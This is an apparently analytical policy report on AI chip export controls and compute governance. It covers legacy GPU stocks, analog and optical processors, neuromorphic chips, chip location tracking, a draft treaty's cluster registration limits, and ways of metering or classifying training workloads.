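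Epoch AI's sales data include about a million A100s and A800s sold since the start of 2022. Together they have the computing power of 320,000 H100s. That was 2% of world capacity at the end of 2025, and about half of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of five leading developers in Epoch AI's comparison, was using. The data exclude gaming cards and earlier sales, but even a million V100s would add less than 1% of world capacity.

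All these chips predate any built-in tracking that a government might require, as do the far more numerous H100s and B200s sold since. The untracked share will shrink faster if the industry grows faster. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The lower figures in the table come from applying that rate to the roughly 11 million H100-equivalents added in 2025. The higher ones start from the estimate that American and Chinese companies will together add about 38 million in 2026. Both ignore retirements, which would make the untracked share smaller.

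| End of year | World stock (million H100-equivalents) | Share sold by end of 2025 | Share sold by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 43–54 | 30–37% | 100% |
| 2027 | 110–150 | 11–15% | 36–39% |
| 2028 | 280–390 | 4–6% | 14–15% |

If every new chip had built-in tracking from January 2027, about 85% of world computing capacity would be trackable two years later. If a shortage of money or electricity slowed the industry's growth, older chips would keep a larger share of that capacity for longer.

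Old chips lose their value for frontier training faster than they wear out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year for the largest training runs. If that growth continued from Grok 4, a leading run in late 2028 would need all the chips sold by the end of 2025, working together for 90 days. An actor who secretly gathered 1% of those chips could train a model about the size of Grok 4. That model would have been at the frontier in mid-2025 but far behind it by 2028.

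A policy meant to preserve a lead can therefore work despite a large stock of untracked chips, as long as new chips are much better and the policy covers them. Such a stock would undermine a policy meant to keep anyone from training a model with 10^25 FLOP, because the chips sold by the end of 2025 could form about 5,000 clusters large enough to train one. Most of these chips, however, belong to five large American companies, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chips that these owners later resell are the most likely to escape notice.

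## Analog and optical processors

Processors that could be made without an advanced factory would be a more lasting problem for chip controls than old GPUs and gaming cards, which came from advanced factories that the United States and its allies can influence. The main candidates are analog and optical chips, which multiply using electric currents or light. Several prototypes use circuits from the 28- or 40-nanometre generation, which Chinese foundries can already make. Their developers often advertise gains of 100 or even 1,000 times over digital chips, but most of these figures are for the multiplication alone or for a larger machine that nobody has built.

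### Multiplying with currents

An analog memory array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell holds a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The array multiplies a matrix by a list of inputs in four steps:

1. Converters turn each input into a voltage and apply it to one row of the grid.
2. Each cell lets through a current equal to the voltage times its conductance.
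3. The currents from all the cells in a column meet on one wire and add up.
4. A converter at the end of each column turns the total back into a digital number.

If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the two cells in a column have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the currents are 2 and 3 microamperes, and the wire carries their sum, 5 microamperes. The other columns do the same with their own weights, so an array with 512 rows and 512 columns performs 262,144 multiplications in one step. A conductance can't be negative, so designers typically use at least two cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

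The weights never move, which removes much of the memory traffic that slows GPUs when they generate text. Most designs use cells that keep their contents without power, such as flash, resistive memory (RRAM) and phase-change memory, in which the resistance of a tiny spot of material depends on how much of it has crystallised.

### Multiplying with light

The simplest optical processors represent each input as the brightness of a light source. A modulator lets through a fraction of the light equal to the weight, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 with weights of 0.4 and 0.25 contribute 0.2 each, so the detector reads 0.4.

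Other designs use phase, the position of a light wave in its cycle. They split a beam in two, delay one half slightly and rejoin the halves, which strengthen or cancel each other depending on the delay. A mesh of these splitters can multiply a vector by a whole matrix. Light loses little energy as it crosses a chip, and several colours can carry different data along the same path. But most optical cores are small and load their weights from ordinary digital memory, so they do less than analog memory arrays to relieve a shortage of HBM.

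### How the savings shrink

The converters often use the most energy and area. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ADC wall", where analog-to-digital converters can use more of both than the analog calculation itself. Larger arrays help, because doubling both dimensions quadruples the multiplications but only doubles the number of converters.

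A small processor from Heidelberg University and its partners illustrates the problem. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the processor has nine optical inputs and three outputs, and performs 0.022 trillion operations a second per watt. Nvidia's H200 reaches about 2.8 trillion per watt on dense 8-bit matrices. Converters and amplifiers use most of the photonic processor's energy.

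Noise limits precision. If a column has 256 weights of 4 bits each and the inputs have 8 bits, the exact total can require 20 bits, far more than a typical converter can resolve. Heat and uneven components add errors. The Heidelberg processor's results were off by 19.4% in a single pass. Averaging four passes cut the error to 10.9% but reduced the speed fourfold. Further averaging could not bring the error much below 3%, mostly because the weights were slightly wrong.

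Analog weights can also drift after programming. Because of manufacturing differences, the same weight file produces a slightly different network on each chip, so Ulmann and colleagues conclude that developers have to train or fine-tune a model for the specific system that will run it. Meyer and colleagues avoided this system-specific training by making their networks tolerate random errors in general, but the networks were tiny.

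Rewriting weights takes time and energy, and it wears out resistive memory. The Heidelberg chip needs 62 milliseconds to change its 27 weights, long enough to process about 62 million sets of inputs. That delay comes from the control electronics, so better engineering could shorten it.

Some of the work also stays digital. Attention multiplies values computed from different tokens, and these values change constantly, so an array of stored weights is poorly suited to it. Digital chips usually hold the KV caches and do the steps between multiplications.

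To illustrate the combined effect with invented numbers, suppose a digital system uses 100 joules on a batch of requests, 70 to multiply by stored weights and 30 for everything else.

1. An analog core does the multiplications with a hundredth of the energy, so the 70 joules become 0.7.
2. The converters and amplifiers add 10 joules.
3. The remaining digital work still takes 30 joules. The total is 40.7, so the whole system is about 2.5 times as efficient as the digital one.
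4. If the core has to average four passes to reduce noise, the core and converters together use 42.8 joules. The total rises to 72.8, and the advantage falls to 1.4 times.

Even a core that used no energy and needed no converters would make this system at most 3.3 times as efficient.

### IBM's analog chips and language models

IBM has built some of the largest analog chips. One from 2023, made at 14 nanometres, holds 8.5 million weights in phase-change memory. IBM mapped a speech-recognition network with about 45 million weights to five such chips, and its accuracy was within a percentage point of the digital version's. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip's memory arrays reach 20 trillion operations a second per watt. IBM's figure for the whole chip was 12.4 trillion, more than four times the H200's, but at lower precision.

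Narayanan and colleagues describe a newer chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that addresses the capacity problem. They bonded a 14-nanometre logic die to a flash memory wafer and set each cell to one of 16 conductances. The chip holds 24 million weights and fits more than 70 times as many into each square millimetre as the 2023 chip. With 8-bit inputs, its results are about as accurate as those computed with 3- to 4-bit digital weights.

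The team used it to run an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. The network classified 95.96% of photos in ten categories correctly, compared with 96.39% in software. With 100 categories, the gap grew from 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. The chip performed only the multiplications. Its arrays perform 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt, about 1.5 times the H200's figure, but the H200's figure covers a complete GPU. The chip's advantage is therefore density more than efficiency. At this density, the 1.6 trillion weights of LongCat-2.0 would take up as much silicon as about 390 H100s, compared with 29,000 for the 2023 design.

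Narayanan and colleagues suggest using analog flash for a language model's large fixed layers and reserving DRAM for the KV cache. Nvidia divides the work in a similar way when it pairs Groq's chips with GPUs. For a country short of HBM, an analog chip that reduced the need for DRAM would be more useful than one that only saved electricity.

In 2025, IBM researchers also ran ALBERT, a small language model that classifies text, on one of the 14-nanometre analog phase-change chips. ALBERT uses the same 7.1 million weights in each of its 12 layers, so the whole set fitted on the chip. Its average score on seven language tests was 1.8 percentage points below the digital version's. Drift lowered the score by roughly another 5 points over 30 days, but recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1 point.

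The work on larger language models relies on simulated hardware. An IBM-led team showed in 2025 that extra training could make Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, tolerate analog noise about as well as it tolerates 4-bit weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) seeks to avoid such training. Another approach keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, adapted this way, scored 75.3% on a test of everyday reasoning at 4% noise and 67.7% at 6.7% noise, compared with 78.9% for the digital model.

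These simulations suggest that language models can tolerate moderate analog errors. They cannot show that a factory could produce billions of cells accurate enough, or that the cells would stay accurate for months. Nobody appears to have run a model with even one billion weights stored in analog memory.

### Peking University's matrix solver

*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built at Peking University that gets precise answers from imprecise memory cells. It solves the equation *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a matrix and *x* is an unknown list of numbers. One analog circuit computes a rough estimate of *x*, and a more precise set of arrays measures its error.

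The method also works with single numbers. Suppose the rough circuit always gives answers that are 20% too low, and it has to solve 4*x* = 10. It first returns 2.0 instead of 2.5. Multiplying 2.0 by 4 gives 8, which is 2 short of 10. The circuit then solves 4*x* = 2 and returns 0.4, which is added to the first answer to give 2.4. The next round gives 2.48. Each round cuts the error to a fifth of what it was.

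Each memory cell stores only three bits, so the precise arrays split longer numbers into three-bit slices. The machine inverted a 16-by-16 matrix with relative errors of around 10^-7 after ten rounds. This precision requires many repeated operations, and even a 4-by-4 problem with 12-bit numbers took 288 low-precision multiplications over three rounds.

Zuo and colleagues estimate from benchmarks that the approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors. The experimental machine used a circuit board with small eight-by-eight arrays, a separate memory chip and a personal computer to control them. It also performs matrix inversion, which is useful in wireless networks and some advanced training methods, whereas running a language model mainly requires matrix multiplication.

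### Optical chips and their headline figures

Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip, described in a 2023 paper, reportedly performs about 74,800 trillion operations a second per watt, tens of thousands of times the H200's figure. Over 99% of those operations took place in a patterned layer that bends light in a fixed way. The count includes every multiplication a computer would need to simulate that layer, but the chip's owner can't load a different matrix into it. In a test on images from only three categories, ACCEL classified 82% correctly.

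Tsinghua's 2024 Taichi chip added adjustable optical parts and reached 160 trillion operations a second per watt. It identified handwritten characters from a set of 1,623 with 91.9% accuracy. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes light-bending designs as best suited to specific image-processing tasks, because users can change little about them.

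Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence, a Chinese company, described the PACE processor in *Nature* in 2025. PACE multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix in three nanoseconds, with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. It found solutions to certain optimisation problems about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs. This is an advantage in response time, but such small matrices leave most of a GPU idle, so the result doesn't mean that PACE could do 100 times as much AI work.

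The American company Lightmatter described a more general processor in the same issue. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second at about 80 watts, including the optical power. The processor ran the image network ResNet and the language model BERT unmodified. This is probably the strongest optical result so far, but an H100 is 15 times as fast and does 1.7 times as many operations per watt.

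Lightmatter's four optical cores work with 65,536 weights at a time. To generate one token with an 8-billion-weight model, they would have to load new weights about 122,000 times. Loading weights this often makes sense only if the cores use each set to process many tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes an earlier analysis that similarly found that optical hardware saves energy mainly with large models and large batches.

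Microsoft's analog optical computer is designed to avoid most conversions between analog and digital. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which light does the multiplications and analog electronics do the steps in between. The signal goes around the loop until it settles, and a converter reads it only at the end. Each pass also pulls the signal towards the right answer, which counteracts noise.

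The machine has 16 light sources and 256 weights. The team extended it to 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks in turn. In the 256-weight version, the digital layers before and after the loop contained about 12,700 weights, 50 times as many as the optical part. Microsoft's headline figure, 500 trillion operations a second per watt, is a projection for a future machine with 100 million weights.

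| Processor | Array and precision | Task | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence PACE, 2025 | 64 × 64, 7.6 bits | Optimisation problems | 3 nanoseconds per multiplication step |
| Lightmatter Envise, 2025 | Four cores of 128 × 128, 16-bit block format | Photos in ten categories | 97.8% of the digital accuracy |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 16 × 16, 9 bits | Handwritten digits and clothing images | Same labels as its digital simulation for 99.8% of inputs |
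| Heidelberg, 2026 | 9 × 3, 11% error after averaging | Photos in ten categories | 72.0% correct |
| Lithium niobate core, 2026 | 16 × 16 | News stories in four categories | 90.5% correct, against 93.0% digitally |

The last row comes from *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026). The paper's processor performed a transformer's main matrix operations, including attention, by splitting them into small blocks and processing the blocks one after another.

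In November 2026 the German company Q.ANT demonstrated a language model on an optical processor paired with an AMD GPU. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the optical chip replaced a computationally intensive attention layer with Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies. Q.ANT says this could save energy and plans to sell such systems in the second half of 2027. Because the system still used a GPU, the demonstration does not show that an optical chip can replace one.

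Keeping the data in optical form between steps would avoid conversions, but noise accumulates. *Temporally plastic photonic processor for real-time adaptive computing* calculates that the processor's signal would remain clean enough for only 17 successive passes. A language model with 80 layers needs several hundred successive multiplications per token.

### Training

Training is harder than inference on analog hardware. The standard method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Ulmann and colleagues explain that this usually needs extra circuits, and that small mismatches between components distort the calculated changes. Developers can calculate these changes digitally instead, but then they need converters between every pair of layers.

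*Equilibrium propagation* is one alternative to backpropagation. The circuit first settles freely on an answer. The trainer then nudges its outputs towards the correct answer and lets the circuit settle again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the voltages across its own cell in the two settled states, so the circuit doesn't need to send error signals backwards. The method suits imperfect components, but developers have little experience using it on large language models.

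Another difficulty is that a memory cell may have only 16 possible conductances, which makes a typical correction much smaller than one step between them. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) addresses this by saving up small corrections and programming a cell only when they add up to a full step. The paper applies this method to fine-tuning Llama models of up to 8 billion weights under analog noise, training only a small set of added weights.

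Saving up corrections before writing them to the cells also reduces wear. Flash cells typically survive between a few thousand and 100,000 rewrites. LongCat-2.0 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which would require 3.5 million corrections to its weights at ten million tokens per step.

Optical weights can change much faster. The processor in *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* updates them up to 60 billion times a second, and it learned to classify images of 112 by 112 pixels. But its peak speed is about 1/8,000 of an H100's. The lithium niobate core that sorted news stories trained on just one task, XOR, which means detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A Tsinghua team reported in 2024 that it had trained optical networks with millions of parameters, mostly in the optical hardware.

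In 2024, researchers working with the French company LightOn used an optical processor to help train transformers with more than a billion weights. The processor only multiplied the error signals by a fixed random matrix, while GPUs ran the model and updated its weights. No one appears to have trained a language model of that size with most of the multiplications done in analog or optical hardware.

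### Where such chips could be made

If these processors succeeded, it would matter because much of their manufacturing lies outside the chokepoints. Peking University's resistive memory was made on a commercial 40-nanometre process, PACE's control chip on a 28-nanometre process, and ACCEL's electronics on a 180-nanometre process. China produces large volumes at all three nodes. The foundry rule's presumption that a chip is an AI processor does not cover planar chips made on processes this old. A purely analog chip may also fall outside 3A090, because that entry requires "digital processing units".

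Some designs are harder to source. Lightmatter's processor combines six chips with a total of 50 billion transistors, and its control logic is made at 12 nanometres. A Chinese designer who ordered something similar abroad would be subject to the foundry rule. SMIC could probably make 14-nanometre logic for a chip like IBM's. Yangtze Memory, China's main flash manufacturer, already bonds logic wafers to flash wafers in its ordinary products. US equipment controls on flash start at 128 layers, and IBM and Micron's team reported results from 48 layers. China might therefore be able to build the analog chip best suited to storing large models.

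Export controls on fast converters could limit optical computing. The United States restricts exports of many fast converters because of their use in radar, and the Heidelberg team used an American programmable chip whose converters handle two to four billion samples a second. Slower converters built into the chip would avoid the dependence on fast ones but give up some of the speed of optical computing.

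The Chinese government seems to see promise in the field. JawaPos' *Tak Lagi Andalkan Chip Konvensional, Tiongkok Kembangkan Komputasi Cahaya untuk AI* reported in June 2026 that China was building a laboratory for optical AI computing amid restrictions on chips. But headlines about optical chips are often about communication rather than computing. For example, *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Peking University system that uses light to connect standard electronic chips.

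Optical links may matter sooner than optical arithmetic. Lightmatter says it is now committed to connecting chips, and most of its recent products do that. Huawei already links its accelerators optically, so cheaper and more efficient links would let it get more out of the Ascend chips it can produce.

### Do FLOP counts miss neuromorphic chips?

In many neuromorphic chips, an artificial neuron sends a brief pulse only when its input is strong enough, and the circuits do little work the rest of the time. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that rules based on floating-point operations (FLOP) will miss powerful systems of this kind. It points out that such chips can be very efficient, that pulses don't correspond neatly to FLOP, and that some chips keep learning during use.

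Sixteen of IBM's NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second, and delivered about 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 GPU. But the H100 was serving a single request, which is the least efficient way to run it, while the NorthPole cards handled 28 at once.

NorthPole is also a weak example of computing that regulators can't count. It is a digital chip, and it ran an ordinary transformer with 4-bit integers. At two operations per weight, the system performed about 170 trillion operations a second. IBM's published specifications give each chip a TPP of roughly 1,700 and a low performance density, so it falls outside both classes of 3A090. The chip's advantage is its 192 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, which TPP doesn't measure in this chip or in Groq's.

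Training thresholds are even less exposed, because they are measured in operations, whatever the chip. But the EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a developer might argue that integer or analog operations don't count. The 2023 US executive order avoided part of this problem by including integer operations. For networks that communicate in pulses, a regulator could count each time a pulse passes through a weight, although the total would not be directly comparable with a transformer's.

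The argument about continual learning is stronger. If a system keeps changing its weights after release, its training has no clear end, and an inspector who tests it once may find a different model later. Kashif and colleagues propose that chips log the share of weights that changed over a given period, which could reveal unexpected learning on any kind of hardware. Their other proposal, reporting the energy used per answer, would be a poor measure of risk, because a chip that recognises handwritten digits would score well on it. They also acknowledge that neuromorphic chips have an immature supply chain and small production runs, so regulators have time to improve their definitions.

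### Results that would make this path serious

Further records for operations per watt in a single core would not change much. More informative results would be:

- **Stored models:** An analog chip or set of chips holds a language model with at least 8 billion weights and stays within one or two percentage points of the digital version's accuracy for a month, with any recalibration included in the cost.
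- **Energy at the plug:** A complete server, including its memory, converters and lasers, uses several times less energy per token than current GPUs while both serve many users.
- **Training from scratch:** A billion-weight language model learns as much per token as it would on GPUs, with analog or optical hardware doing most of the multiplications. With 20 billion tokens, this would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or three and a half days on one H100 at 40% utilisation.
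- **Production:** A Chinese factory ships thousands of working chips from a mature process, and an internet company orders more after using them.

The first two results would threaten controls on HBM and inference chips even if analog training never worked. A successful training run would be only a first step, because the yardstick of 10^25 FLOP is more than 80,000 times as large.

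## Whether chip tracking and cluster limits would cover other hardware

Some policy proposals would monitor chips long after they are sold, so they could in principle reach hardware that the export rules miss. A US bill would require checks on where exported chips are, a draft treaty would make owners register all but the smallest clusters, and some researchers want to detect AI training from a machine's activity. All three proposals suit GPUs better than other hardware.

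### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. As quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), it would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism could be hardware, software or a physical measure, as long as it was feasible when the bill became law. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location.

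The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

In November 2026 the bill was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of measures to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill by 8 December, the date of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

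### How a timed signal locates a chip

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The usual method depends on the speed of light:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its silicon and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.
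4. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. The chip is therefore at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond that passed.

If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 kilometres away. That rules out China's Hainan island, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the real limit is closer to 800 kilometres. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or a roundabout route can delay the signal. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

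*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security circuits that could sign its replies to those servers.

The location test doesn't depend on how the chip multiplies matrices. A TPU or a Groq LPU could respond to it as well as a GPU if its designer gave it a protected key and a way to sign messages. The test locates the key, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. Inspections don't need a key, but Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner could prepare for those more easily than for surprise visits.

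### Which chips the bill would miss

As introduced, the bill covered chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the export control list and in a few related entries. Google's Ironwood, Groq's LPU and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor all exceed the main limit in 3A090, so exporters would have to secure them too. But like 3A090, the bill would leave out FPGAs and most gaming cards, and possibly CPUs and purely analog chips. The requirement applies only to exports and transfers abroad, so TPUs that Google keeps in American data centres would stay untracked. Many of the chips that companies sold before the rule took effect would also stay untracked.

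The bill's most important gap is chips that Chinese companies design and make. The Commerce Department can refuse to let Nvidia export a chip that lacks a location mechanism, but it has no similar power over Huawei's sales inside China. Even if Huawei reported where its chips were, the information would be of little use, because Ascend chips are expected to be in China. The bill could make it harder to smuggle Nvidia chips into China, but it would do nothing about the roughly 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

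### A treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents

A treaty that included China could reach those chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the yardstick run, and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

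To enforce these limits, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing speed or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Unlike the Chip Security Act, the treaty would therefore cover old chips as well as new ones. Owners would keep these clusters in declared facilities that inspectors could visit. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and links, and countries would update it every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

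The limit is low because a small cluster can do a lot of computing over time. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, 10^24 in two years, and 10^25, the size of the yardstick run, in 20 years.

The draft defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI, but lets the term include other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They convert different chips into H100-equivalents by adding up their total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. A cluster must register if its total TPP exceeds 253,184 or its memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes.

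The table applies both limits to the hardware in earlier sections. It gives the smallest number of chips that would exceed each limit.

| Chip | By computing speed | By memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia H20 | 107 | 14 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 21 | 11 |
| Google Ironwood | 7 | 7 |
| Nvidia V100 | 127 | 41 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, gaming card | 48 | 54 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 43 | About 5,600 |
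| Altera Agilex 7 M, FPGA | 358 | 41 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, CPU | 61 | Depends on the definition |

The memory limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory but little computing speed, such as the H20 and the FPGA. The speed limit covers the LPU, which has almost no memory. In a 2026 simulation, Rahman found that developers could, at extra cost, get around a limit based only on computing speed, and advised regulators to count memory too.

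CPUs cause more trouble. Sixty-one Xeons fit in about 31 ordinary servers, and many companies that do no AI own more than that. If "accelerator memory" included a CPU's ordinary memory, a single well-equipped server could exceed the memory limit. The treaty's administrators would have to register a large part of the world's data centres or exempt CPUs, which would also exempt machines such as LineShine, China's CPU-based supercomputer. Older CPUs are less of a problem, because it would take about 2,300 of the 44-core servers used in the SLIDE experiment to exceed the speed limit.

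The conversion is also imprecise. LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s by 16-bit speed but 22,000 by TPP, because its processors are four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while the H100 is twice as fast. This difference doesn't affect whether LineShine must register, but it could matter for a smaller machine near the limit.

### Non-AI computing and chip factories

Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters their treaty would cover, including those that only run scientific simulations. Inspectors could adjust their methods to the facility, with less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. The treaty's technical body could also restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to separate AI from other work. For example, it could require LineShine's operators to turn off low-precision arithmetic and keep only 64-bit arithmetic for simulations. This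 would also prevent legitimate AI work on the machine.

The treaty would also monitor production, from the factories that make HBM and processor dies through testing, packaging and assembly. Countries would stop making AI chips at any factory where inspectors could not track the output. This would cover SMIC and CXMT as well as TSMC and SK Hynix.

Inspectors would recognise today's AI chips mainly by their HBM and matrix multipliers. Some of the chips in earlier sections, such as Groq's and Taalas's, lack one or both. The draft also treats AI chips as a subset of chips made at 28 nanometres or below, so a 40-nanometre analog processor, like the one at Peking University, would fall outside the definition however fast it was. That conflicts with the drafters' commentary, which calls for monitoring any sufficiently powerful cluster that someone could configure for AI. The drafters could fix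 this by removing the 28-nanometre limit from the definition.

The training limits have fewer gaps of this kind. The draft counts operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher, so a developer could not argue, as one might under the EU's threshold, that integer operations don't count.

The limits would get harder to apply over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, or roughly two RTX 4090s, after three years. In response, they propose restricting research on more efficient training and on better chips, including consumer hardware suited to training. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

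### Recognising training from a machine's activity

A regulator may know where a cluster is without knowing what it is used for. *Workload classification* is meant to infer this from telemetry, the measurements that computers record as they run. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The classifiers used power consumption and network traffic for the whole cluster, and processor and memory activity for each machine. Another possible signal is the share of multiply-and-add steps among the instructions a chip carries out.

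Even at this accuracy, a classifier could raise many false alarms in a large data centre, which runs many jobs. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 jobs are large training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It will correctly flag 95 training runs, along with 495 other jobs that inspectors then have to rule out. Ansari also notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when developers spread training over several cloud companies.

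The MIT data come from a university cluster of Nvidia V100s. To use the method on a different kind of chip, a regulator would have to repeat much of the work:

- **Measurements:** An ASIC from Google or Huawei has its own activity counters, which may not match Nvidia's. On an FPGA, the owner designs most of the circuit and could design its counters too, so a regulator would need sensors outside the chip.
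- **Examples:** Researchers would need to run known training, inference and non-AI jobs on the new chip and record the results. They would probably have to repeat this for each major generation.
- **Signals:** Heavy use of external memory is informative on a GPU, but an LPU barely uses external memory for anything. Analog processors use much of their power in converters.
- **False alarms:** Scientific simulations on CPUs also multiply large matrices, so the classifier would have to learn the difference on those machines.

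Some signs of training should also appear on non-GPU hardware, because they come from the training algorithm. Most training repeats the same calculation for weeks, and the chips exchange corrections after every step, so power use and network traffic tend to rise and fall together. Training methods that need less communication between chips weaken the network traffic pattern on any hardware.

### Meters built into the chip

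A meter inside each chip could count operations directly. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Location checks by software and chip registers could be ready soon, but secure operation counters still need research. The ratings are one author's reading of published work.

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, although Nvidia did not design them to resist a dishonest owner. An FPGA is harder to meter, because a counter of multiplications would miss designs that mostly use table lookups instead, such as LUT-LLM. In an analog chip, one could estimate operations by counting how often the converters read each array and multiplying by the number of weights in it. Ansari's review does not systematically cover optical, neuromorphic or quantum hardware, so its ratings can't be used to judge how soon such meters would be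 possible there.

How secure a meter must be depends on who might attack it, and Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary:

- Companies that want to avoid fees or reports would mostly attack the software. Signed firmware and similar protections, which already exist on some chips, could stop many of these attacks.
- Well-funded private groups could also attack individual chips physically, for example by measuring tiny changes in power use to work out a secret key.
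- States with specialised laboratories could alter almost any single chip, but not thousands of them. They are more likely to add a hidden flaw at the design stage or in the factory.

Ansari argues that a meter should make cheating cost the first two groups more than complying, and should leave evidence if a state tampers with it. This reasoning works for imported chips, but a state that makes its own accelerators can omit the meter. Other countries would need access to its factories and chip designs to check whether it had.

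There is also little time to put the mechanisms in place. Ansari relies on an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A programme begun in 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari expects the United States and its allies to lose their leverage over chip manufacturing between about 2032 and 2036, as production spreads and training becomes easier to distribute.

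### Checks that work on any hardware

Other checks don't depend on what is inside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers for verifying rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Three of the layers rely on technical devices and three on people.

| Layer | What other hardware would change | Main limit |
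|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Every designer would have to add them | Researchers have broken many such features |
| Taps on the links between chips | Each brand's links could need a new device | Encryption can hide the data |
| Power and other sensors on servers | Inspectors would need to learn each chip's normal readings | Too imprecise for small jobs |
| Whistleblowers | Little | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
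| Interviews with staff | Little | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Little | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues also list weaker checks that can support the main layers, such as satellite images, inspections and financial audits. Several should work better on unusual hardware because it is less efficient. The yardstick run, for example, would draw 4.1 megawatts on H100s but 20 on Agilex FPGAs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 13 megawatts if they were H100s. By power use alone, the FPGA cluster would be easier to find than such a data centre, even though it has less than a third of the computing speed. The newest custom chips, such as Ironwood, would be harder to detect by power use because they draw less than H100s for the same work.

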